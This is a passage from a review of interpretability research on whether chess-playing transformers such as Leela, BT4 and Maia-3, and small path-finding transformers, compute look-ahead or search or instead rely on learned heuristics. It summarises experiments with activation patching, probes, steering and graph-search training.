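The same ordering held for moves three to five and, less clearly, for moves five to seven. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move to the first, especially when the opponent captured the piece that made the third move and the fifth move landed elsewhere. We would expect an algorithm to reuse one mechanism at different points in a line, and this reuse makes a separate rule for every depth less likely. However, some groups of puzzles didn't fit the pattern.

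Other results fit better with a collection of specialized rules. The head L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more in those that don't. In three-move puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect. The network may spread the computation over many heads in these puzzles, or it may use a different method.

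To look for more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Leela also had to give a high probability to the reply and third move that followed each one. Cruz excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of both lines to land on four different squares. Only about 600 puzzles qualified.

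With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely too. This is good evidence that the network represents the later part of both lines, because patching the end of one line changes the choice between them.

The rise in A's probability doesn't require a separate step in which the network compares the lines. Suppose A and B have logits a and b, and every other move has negligible probability. The softmax function then gives

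log odds of A = a − b

If patching lowers b by 1, the log odds of A rise by 1 even though the calculation for A has not changed. If A's probability was 50 per cent, it would rise to 73 per cent. Any network that scores its moves separately would show this effect, whether it computes the scores by following lines of play or by matching patterns.

Cruz's study of L12H12 is consistent with the network scoring each line of moves separately. In these puzzles, the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between lines. This could still be part of a search, since a search can evaluate candidates independently and compare only their final scores. It is still unclear whether each score measures how good the line's outcome is.

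A further test is evidence against a general procedure. The Lichess collection contained no positions where two different first moves each forced checkmate by the third move, following the capture pattern in the knight puzzle, so Cruz composed some. Even in relatively simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. L12H12 still attended to the relevant squares, though weakly in a position where the network chose another move. After Cruz changed that position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, the network chose a mating line and the head attended to those squares much more strongly.

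A procedure that followed forced lines to checkmate should handle two mates as well as one. The failure with two mates suggests that the mechanism depends partly on familiar patterns, but there were few handmade positions, and they may have differed from the training positions in other ways. Cruz concedes that the study can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

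### Separate pathways for separate moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through every layer of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network with 32 heads per layer. Because one neuron or head can serve several purposes, they trained simpler replacement layers to imitate the network's MLPs and attention. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any square. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "opponent's knight" or "square that this bishop can reach".

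To trace a move, Rui Lin and colleagues switched off one active feature at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features and connected those that affected one another. They call the resulting network of causes a reasoning pathway.

The pathway traced for the knight sacrifice included a feature for the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. Other features carried information back to g6 about the rook's attack. This agrees with the account by Jenner and colleagues, and comes from a different network and a method that doesn't begin by looking for future moves. However, it is only one example, and the replacement layers copy the originals imperfectly, explaining as little as about 60 per cent of the variance in some layers.

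Rui Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each and computed

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

The average overlap was 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features out of each 100. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17 per cent. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63 per cent. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for features in the other move's pathway.

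The paper describes this as parallel reasoning across candidate moves. The measurements show that the network evaluates different moves largely through separate features. But a bag of heuristics could produce the same result if one set of rules favoured the knight move and another favoured a queen move. The output stage also encourages separation because it reads each move from its own pair of squares, and Rui Lin and colleagues connect the parallelism to this design. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether a pathway works through a sequence of future moves.

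One of their cases shows how the network can fail to choose a win in one move. White can capture the pawn on h7 with the queen and give immediate checkmate, but BT4 slightly preferred a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, changed the answer dramatically. Switching off a feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect:

| White's move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the g2 pawn feature switched off |
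|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Rui Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. With the pawn on g2, features related to the safety of White's queen and king favour a more cautious move. A program that checked the position after the queen move would find that the game was over, so defence would no longer matter. The network instead appears to have added up considerations for and against each move, and the mate did not override the others.

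Such failures are rare. On Lichess puzzles, BT4 without search solved 99.6 per cent of mates in one, 97.0 per cent of mates in two and 89.0 per cent of mates in three. Accuracy fell to 77.6 per cent for mates in four and 70.7 per cent for mates in five. One would expect this decline if the network looked ahead but had too few layers for long lines, but also if it relied on patterns, since long combinations have more variations and each appears less often in training.

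### Whether this amounts to search

Cruz's experiment provides moderate evidence that the network generates several candidate lines, as search requires, at least when two moves are almost equally attractive. The network also compares moves in a minimal sense, because every legal move receives a logit and the highest one wins. Evidence is still lacking that these logits come from evaluating the positions at the ends of the lines.

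The closest thing to such evidence is an unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan. His group set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate, and examined the network's estimate of its winning chances. The estimate stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as if the network no longer found a checkmate.

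This is how a maximum behaves. If two lines are each worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0, then

max(1, 1) = 1, max(0, 1) = 1, max(0, 0) = 0

A player with two winning lines can still win after losing one of them. A maximum over the player's moves would therefore fall only when both lines are removed, whereas a simple sum would fall by the same amount each time. Taking this maximum is a central step in chess search, so a careful version of this experiment would be valuable. Jenner said they had only tried it briefly, because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically. The result could also come from a rule that recognizes a winning attack if either of two patterns is present.

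On present evidence, Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions and sometimes represents more than one line, but nobody has established that it searches. If it does, the search is probably narrow and shallow, and learned patterns probably determine which lines it represents. Parts of the look-ahead mechanism are more general than the simplest heuristics in the arithmetic models, since L12H12 connects moves at several depths.

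### How the puzzles and the training affect the conclusion

The filtering limits how widely these findings apply. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that Leela solves, and discarded most of the original 900,000 because the weaker network could solve them. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead happens in every position but often makes no difference because heuristics already give the right answer. Even among the selected puzzles, the interventions had no noticeable effect on some. He said his group could often find a reasonable explanation for these cases, but accepted that readers might not be convinced.

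Keeping only solved puzzles probably also raises the probe's score, since the network is more likely to represent the correct third move when it finds the correct first one. But the filters did not select puzzles for the internal effects that the researchers later measured. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeated the analyses on another set of puzzles, makes this point about both datasets. The filtering therefore did not directly produce the large difference between 1.88 and 0.55.

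The selected puzzles also have a less obvious bias toward sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles. For L12H12, the main result reversed, and the single weight between the third and first moves mattered less than the other 4,095 together. This head may have a special role in sacrifices rather than in look-ahead generally.

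Leela was trained to predict the results of tree search. It could do this by calculating some lines internally or by storing patterns that usually predict the search's result, and success on ordinary puzzles doesn't distinguish the two. Leela is also poor evidence that look-ahead would develop in a network trained without examples from search.

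## When learned preferences overrule look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead on puzzles it solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. In many of these puzzles, the network ranks the winning move first at a middle layer, but the last layers replace it with a safer move.

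### Reading a move at every layer

The logit lens must be adapted for Leela because the network rescales the residual stream after every addition, and its output stage was trained on vectors that had been through all the rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network to the end but set the output of every attention and MLP step after the chosen layer to zero, leaving only the rescaling. They then passed the vectors of all 64 squares through the output stage to get a probability for each legal move. They did not use the tuned lens because it is trained to bring each layer's output closer to the final one, which would hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

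In one of their puzzles, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 with check, White captures it with a pawn, and Black's rook gives checkmate on h6. The top choice changes several times on the way through the network:

| Depth | Most probable move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Layer 0 | Queen takes e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes d2 | 26.0% | 7.6% |
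| Layer 6 | Knight to g3, check | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Full network | Knight to g3, check | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Before the first layer, no information has moved between squares, and the lens shows little more than a preference for queen moves. The early layers favour captures, and checks become prominent later. This order is only approximate, since the solution leads at layer 6 before losing its lead to a queen check that gives away the queen. In some other puzzles, the solution leads almost from the start, while in others it barely appears until the last few layers.

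To find out how well each layer's choices would work in real games, Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between players that each used the most probable move at one depth. They measured the results in Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The player that used layer 0 had a rating of 609, compared with 993 for layer 5 and 1117 for layer 11. The rating then rose steeply, to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. By the formula, the full network should score about 97 per cent against a player that stops one layer earlier. The researchers also ran these players as bots on Lichess, where ratings again rose slowly through the middle layers and sharply at the end.

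The steady gains suggest that the lens measures something meaningful, though it may understate what the middle layers have computed. On 10,000 positions from games between computers, the ranking of the legal moves correlated little with the final ranking until about layer 12. Yet the probabilities were about as spread out in the middle layers as at the end. The last layers therefore reorder the moves rather than gradually strengthening the move that already ranked first, though a bag of heuristics could also do this if its most influential rules were in the last layers.

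### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network solves it at some middle layer but not in its final output. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. Judging from the paper's figures, roughly 450 of the puzzles it failed were forgotten ones. The team also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

For closer study, they applied the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to select hard puzzles, and collected 8,648 forgotten positions and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, despite missing the first move, gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

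In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The full network prefers to retreat the queen to c8:

| Depth | Queen takes f1, check | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

At layer 13, the capture is about 13 times as probable as the retreat, but after the last layer, the retreat is more than six times as probable as the capture. The last layer therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 80.

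Leela's second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. When the researchers played the capture and ran the network again, this output gave Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning. After the retreat, it gave Black a 98.9 per cent chance of losing. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore almost always have corrected the mistake, which suggests that the network does not reliably make this comparison in a single pass.

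### Whether look-ahead still works in them

A correct choice at a middle layer doesn't prove that the network calculated anything. In the queen puzzle, the winning capture is already the top move at layer 0, where four different queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability. A crude preference for captures would explain that. Of the correct first moves in the forgotten positions, 77.9 per cent are captures and 76.9 per cent are checks, and the earlier layers favour both kinds of move anyway.

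Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten positions. Again, patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect on the correct move, mostly in the middle and late layers. Probes identified that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten positions, so the positions themselves may account for part of the difference.

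They also repeated the ablation of the single attention weight in L12H12 that connects the third move's square to the first move's. As in solved puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it had a larger effect than ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen puzzle, it reduced the probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead accounted for much of that 5.8 per cent.

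Sandmann and colleagues also tested the middle layers more directly, using forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. Ablating the one weight in L12H12 removed that lead in 29.9 per cent of them, a strong effect for a single weight. In the rest, the correct move kept its lead, perhaps because other heads also carried look-ahead information or because rules about captures and checks favoured the same move.

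The paper concludes that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles and that the network computes the solution but doesn't use it. The evidence supports this for many forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't establish that look-ahead found the solution in every one. A puzzle can also count as forgotten when a preference for captures happened to favor the correct move and a different preference then replaced it.

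### The shift towards safety

In the ordinary puzzle collection, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones. Among the 8,648 selected positions, the figure is 87.3 per cent, although the filters used to select them favour sacrifices. In 68.3 per cent of these positions, the network chooses a quiet move instead of the solution.

After the last attention step, the network still solves 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so in those cases the last MLP must make the network prefer a different move. An MLP works on each square separately, so it can only change how much weight the network gives to information that attention has already collected there.

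To describe the change, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. Each term scores one property of a position, such as the safety of a king, in hundredths of a pawn. For a term c, they measured the average change that a layer's choices would produce:

preference for c = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king's safety by 40 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80 per cent and the quiet move 20 per cent has a preference of −30. If the next layer reverses the percentages, the preference rises to 0. On this measure, the early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own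 king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This correlation doesn't show that concern for safety causes the mistakes, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to reverse it by steering. They found the direction d in a layer's activity that would most increase the full network's preference for a given term, averaging over positions from ordinary games rather than puzzles. They then changed the activity h to

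h′ = h + α × L × d

where L is the average length of the activity vectors at that layer, d has length 1, and α sets the strength and sign. The best result came from reducing the preference for removing the opponent's threats, at layer 13 and with α = −0.5. The share of ordinary puzzles solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten positions, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

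This is good evidence that the late preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. However, the change was large, half the length of a typical activity vector, and it did more than restore answers that earlier layers had found. With it, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive, so any push towards aggression should turn some wrong answers into right ones.

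The preference is also useful in most games. The last layer, which causes most of the forgetting, adds about 600 points to the player's rating. A rule such as "do not leave your queen where it can be captured" is right in the vast majority of positions, and a network that ignored it would lose many games for each good sacrifice it found.

### Whether the training objective is to blame

Leela learned to imitate a tree search, so if the search itself had favoured the quiet moves, the network would have been doing what its training asked for. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. At each step, this search follows the move with the highest value of

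Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result found after the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has visited it, and c controls how much the search explores. A low P delays the first visits to a good move, but once the search has found the win behind it, Q rises and the visits accumulate.

The training target for each move is its share of the visits. On average, the target gave 93.1 per cent to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The network's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

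loss = −Σ target(m) × ln p(m)

If the target put all its weight on the queen capture in the earlier example, the loss would be −ln 0.306, or about 1.2, at layer 13 and −ln 0.058, or about 2.8, for the full network. In 77.5 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the answer at layer 13 was closer to the target than the final answer was.

So the objective would have penalized the network for its choice. The researchers think these positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference that works in its usual positions to exceptions where that preference fails. This also explains why forgotten puzzles do less harm to the complete engine. With enough search, Leela still finds the right move, though it would need less if it started from the probabilities at layer 13. On puzzles the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

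Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know precisely how the network implements the preference for safety. They ran their causal tests on only one network. Stockfish's terms are human concepts that may not match what the network represents, and they describe the position only one move ahead, so they may miss preferences about later consequences.

### What more training changes

If the correct move remains near the top of the network's ranking, further training might restore it to first place. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried this with BT4, the larger Leela network that Rui Lin and colleagues also studied. BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 puzzle positions, and the correct move was its second choice in 71 per cent of those 6,840.

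They trained the network for about two thousand steps on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for good results and penalizing it for giving up moves that the original network had rated as promising. Accuracy on whole puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the network's playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. The training corrected 29 per cent of the positions where the solution had ranked second, but none of the 390 where the original network had given the solution a probability below 5 per cent.

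Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on game results reverses the kind of override that Sandmann and colleagues found. Their results fit this conjecture, but they did not examine BT4's choices layer by layer, so they can't tell whether an earlier layer had solved these puzzles. A solution can also rank second because it never ranked first at any layer.

They trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy rose much further, to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by 258 rating points. They attribute the loss to training on positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games. The training may instead have weakened a useful preference for safe moves, but they didn't test for that. Either way, a network can get better at finding combinations while getting worse at chess, so a high puzzle score is weak evidence that look-ahead governs its play in general.

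### Skill and depth

Leela's strength rises steeply in its final layers, which might mean that stronger play comes from longer calculation in later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a related question in Maia-3, a network with eight layers and 23 million weights. Maia-3 was trained to imitate human players and receives a rating as part of its input, so a researcher can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing any weights.

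Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the logit of a given move changed. He summarized the results as an average depth,

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all heads and "effect" is the size of the change. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For pawns, bishops and rooks making the same kind of attack, it increased by between 0.52 and 0.55 layers. The increase occurred at every one of the 18 steps in rating.

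The deeper heads added to the shallow ones rather than replacing them. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the top rating as at the bottom. This can raise the average depth without any change in the shallow head. In an invented example, if a head in layer 2 has a constant effect of 0.6 and a head in layer 5 grows from 0.1 to 0.6, the average depth, weighted by effect, rises from 2.4 to 3.5.

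The shift suggests that a higher rating brings in more specialized detectors of particular patterns, rather than longer look-ahead. Litman compared how far the solution shifted with how far the best alternative shifted in the same position. The solution's extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the extra shift did not clearly grow with longer checkmates. Sacrifices had no clear extra shift, while knight forks had the largest, at 0.51 layers. The layer 5 head also appears to attend along knight moves.

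However, Litman did not test Maia-3 for representations of future moves, so the study does not show whether this network looks ahead. The average depth increased even for blunders, which become less probable as the rating rises. The number of layers that affect a move also does not measure how many future moves the network represents, because the network may use several layers to recognize one pattern on the present board, or a single layer to carry information between two moves in a line.

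### Why "heuristics or search" is a poor question about a whole network

Leela contains specific components that connect future moves to present ones and broad preferences that can outweigh them, and both affect the same logits. L12H12 may carry enough information to put the sacrifice first in a solved puzzle. In a forgotten puzzle, the same head still raises the sacrifice's probability, but the preference for safety raises another move's probability more. Calling the whole network a searcher or a bag of heuristics would not help predict whether it will solve a given puzzle.

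A more useful question is how much look-ahead contributes to a particular choice and what else contributes, which researchers can partly measure. In the queen puzzle, removing one look-ahead connection lowered the log odds of the winning capture by 1.79, while the last layer shifted the log odds between the capture and the retreat by about 4.4. These figures come from different comparisons, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest how a working look-ahead mechanism can fail to determine the move.

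This makes networks harder to inspect. Someone who found the look-ahead components and assumed that they control the output would expect Leela to play the sacrifices it drops. Someone who saw only the quiet moves would conclude that it had failed to look ahead. Steering changed which influence prevailed without adding any ability to look ahead. Training could do the same, so a network might start to behave much more like a planner without forming a new planning mechanism.

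## Finding paths in trees, graphs and mazes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and textbook algorithms find routes between its nodes. Researchers can therefore compare a path-finding network's mechanism with a known algorithm. They can't do this with Leela, because nobody can write down a short procedure that picks the right move in every chess position. Transformers with only a few layers can learn small versions of the path-finding task. Researchers have traced the mechanism further in these networks than in Leela, and some of what they found is close to an algorithm.

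### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees. A tree is a graph that branches out from a root, so every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each prompt listed the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, then named the goal, which was always a leaf (a node with no children), and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time.

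The model could not write notes between steps, so it had to work out each step in a single pass through its six layers. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Memorization can't explain this, because the paper's formula gives about 10²⁰ possible trees.

The path from a tree's root to a goal is easier to find by starting at the goal. Any child of the root might lead to the goal, but every node except the root has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network climbs up from the goal, a method they call backward chaining.

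The first layer gathers the information needed for the climb. An edge from A to B appears in the prompt as two tokens, and the attention head copies the identity of A to the position of B. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the answer has to appear. A linear probe for the whole edge at B's position had an F1-score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. For the goal at the last position, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

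A head in each later layer can then climb one edge. It finds the edge that ends at the highest node reached so far and copies that edge's starting node to the last position. Layer ℓ therefore writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so six layers can climb five edges.

### A five-node tree, layer by layer

Suppose the root A has two children, B and C. B is a leaf. C has one child, D, and D has one child, E, which is the goal. The network is at A and has to choose between B and C.

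| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of every edge and copies the goal | E |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at E | E, D |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at D | E, D, C |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at C | E, D, C, A |
| 5 and 6 | No climbing left to do | E, D, C, A |

The climb has reached A through C, so the network outputs C without having to check B. It then climbs from E again, this time only as far as C, and outputs D. Brinkmann and colleagues give more detail on how the chain of nodes grows than on how the network detects that the climb has reached the network's current position.

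To test this account, they used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching that swaps activity only between inputs for which a hypothesis predicts the same content. In the five-node tree, the head in layer 3 should write C. If the hypothesis is right, its output could come from a completely different tree, as long as the node two edges above the goal in that tree is also C. The score is

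share of performance recovered = (loss after swaps − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

where the loss measures how bad the predictions are. A score of 1 means that the swaps did no harm, and 0 means that they left the network no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the swaps would have damaged the answer if the heads had carried other information that the network needed.

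### Paths too long to climb

On 16-node trees with paths of more than five edges, the heads in the first four layers still climb from the goal, but those in the last two layers do something else.

While the network traces a path up the tree from the goal at the last position, it traces paths from other nodes at earlier positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These positions hold commas, or edge tokens whose information the network has already copied elsewhere, so the network can use them as working memory. The network sets their starting nodes before it processes the goal, and each register token usually starts from the same node label regardless of the tree's structure. Some of the resulting partial paths will be useless, but one may overlap with the path from the goal.

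In the five-node tree, suppose the last position holds E and D while a register token holds D and C. Both contain D, so one more attention step can join them into E, D, C. Joining such short pieces saves no steps, but joining two pieces of four edges covers eight edges in one step. When the researchers replaced the activity of the register tokens after layer 4, the answers did not change for paths of up to four edges, hardly changed for five, and changed a lot for longer paths.

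The network also has a fallback that looks like the rules in the arithmetic models. In the last two layers, every edge except those leaving the present node raises the logit of the node where it starts and lowers the logit of the node where it ends. Each node already on the path also lowers its own logit. If every such push has size 1, the five-node tree gives these sums:

| Node | Edge C to D | Edge D to E | Already on the path | Sum |
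|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule favours C because C is a child of A and has a child of its own. The calculation doesn't use the goal, so it would still favour C if the goal were B, although the climb from B would then give the answer immediately. The rule works best where the climb is too short. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving only three for side branches, so a wrong turn on a long path usually leads straight to a leaf.

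When the researchers left the inputs to the register mechanism and this rule untouched, causal scrubbing recovered most of the network's performance on paths of every length. The network therefore combines an algorithm that works up to a fixed depth with a heuristic for harder cases.

Backward chaining is goal-directed look-ahead but not search, because it follows one line and has no alternatives to reject. The register tokens are a little closer to search, since they hold several pieces of path and the network uses one that fits. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, though a first look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

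### Growing sets of reachable nodes

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which a node can have several parents, so climbing from the goal also involves choices. Every edge has a direction and no route leads back to where it began. The network received the edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path between them. They measured the difficulty of each problem by

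required look-ahead = the smaller of (length of the path to the goal) and (length of the longest wrong branch)

because a network can also find the right branch by following the others to their ends. The five-node tree has a required look-ahead of only 1, since B is a dead end.

They hypothesized that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set and adds that node's own set. Suppose nine nodes form a line from 1 to 9. At first, node 1's set extends only to node 2. One merge extends it to 3, a second to 5 and a third to 9. After m merges, the set can reach

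2^m edges

so three merges cover a distance that would take eight single steps. The network could also work backwards and store the nodes from which each node is reachable.

To look for this algorithm, they changed attention weights one at a time in a six-layer network and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find what each of these weights depended on. They could trace a series of merges to the answer in almost all of 2,000 test problems, but the same analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

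If the network computes these sets for every node, it comes close to search, because it has information about each available step and can choose one whose set contains the goal. But Saparov and colleagues counted a problem as explained if merges connected the nodes on the correct path. Their results are therefore good evidence about how the network finds the correct path, but weaker evidence that it also works out where the other branches lead.

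### What the training graphs teach

Whether the network learned to do this depended on its training graphs. Saparov and colleagues compared networks with the same structure, each of which saw 883 million examples:

- **Random graphs.** Most had a required look-ahead of 1 or 2, and more than 6 was astronomically unlikely. The network had low accuracy on harder problems, even at a look-ahead of 5, which did occur in its training.
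- **Stars.** Several straight lines of nodes led out from the start. The network did reasonably well on the balanced graphs below but worse on random ones.
- **Balanced graphs.** All the possible values of required look-ahead were equally common, and extra nodes and edges removed clues such as the start being the only node with no parent. The network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

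Even balanced training did not produce a fully general procedure. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 also solved problems at 13 and 14 but failed beyond that, whereas a textbook algorithm would have kept working until the layers ran out. The network often merged smaller sets than the largest ones available, so the sets grew more slowly than they could have. The researchers point out that training did not push the network to do better, because it had more layers than its problems needed.

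Training problems can also be too hard. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected at all. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it for graphs with a diameter of up to

3^L

where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Two layers can therefore handle a diameter of 9, and three layers 27. Graphs within this limit push training towards the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond it push training towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has, presumably because well-connected nodes are more likely to belong to the same large part of the graph. When the researchers removed the graphs that were too large, both the simplified network and a standard transformer learned the exact algorithm.

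Random graphs rarely required more than a step or two of look-ahead, so training on them did little to make the network learn to search deeper. Training on graphs beyond the network's capacity favours a heuristic because the algorithm cannot solve them. The same kind of network can therefore learn either an algorithm or a heuristic, depending on its training data, and which data favours the algorithm depends on the number of layers.

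*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) measured how sharply accuracy can fall at such a limit. A transformer with three layers had to follow a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. Its accuracy was 100 per cent at three steps, 46.1 per cent at four and 25.1 per cent at five. The paper's theory had predicted that three layers could follow four steps only if the facts came in a suitable order, and could not follow five.

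### Larger graphs and written steps

Networks can also fail to learn an algorithm that they have enough layers to run. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, starting from 14 sets of random weights for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the networks larger did not reliably help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the good one.

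*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also found that fewer training runs succeed as graphs grow. However, it attributes part of the difficulty to peculiarities of its task, in which several straight paths lead out from one node. Failure on such a task therefore doesn't come only from difficulty in learning search.

Writing out intermediate steps reduces the work a network must do in each pass. In depth-first search, a program follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to the last junction and tries another. If the network writes down each node it visits, it can read the list later instead of holding the whole search in its layers. Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough to learn to search this way at every graph size they tried. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn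 the task, though they needed fewer examples.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, under favourable conditions, a single-layer transformer can learn to search for paths in trees, including trees absent from training, if it writes out its steps. The transformer first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it.

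Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extended this to directed graphs with loops and dead ends. They measured the size of an attention layer as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. For a dense graph of N nodes, one layer needs a size that grows with N², while with two layers a size proportional to N × log N is enough for depth-first search. They also proved that training can find the two-layer solution, given suitably designed examples. Extra layers could allow the network to check which nodes are within reach before it commits to a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look ahead

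1 + 2^(k−3) steps

which is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. This result shows that suitable weights exist, and the proof about training does not cover these deeper networks.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that one missing step can stop a learned search procedure from working on deeper trees. The network explores a tree that it cannot see in advance. After training on trees one level deep, it was as accurate as desired on those, but its performance fell exponentially on deeper trees. It had learned most of depth-first search, but it usually failed to move back up after trying all the children of a node below the root. Further training on trees two levels deep, which changed only one of its weight matrices, taught it this step, and it could then search deeper trees as well.

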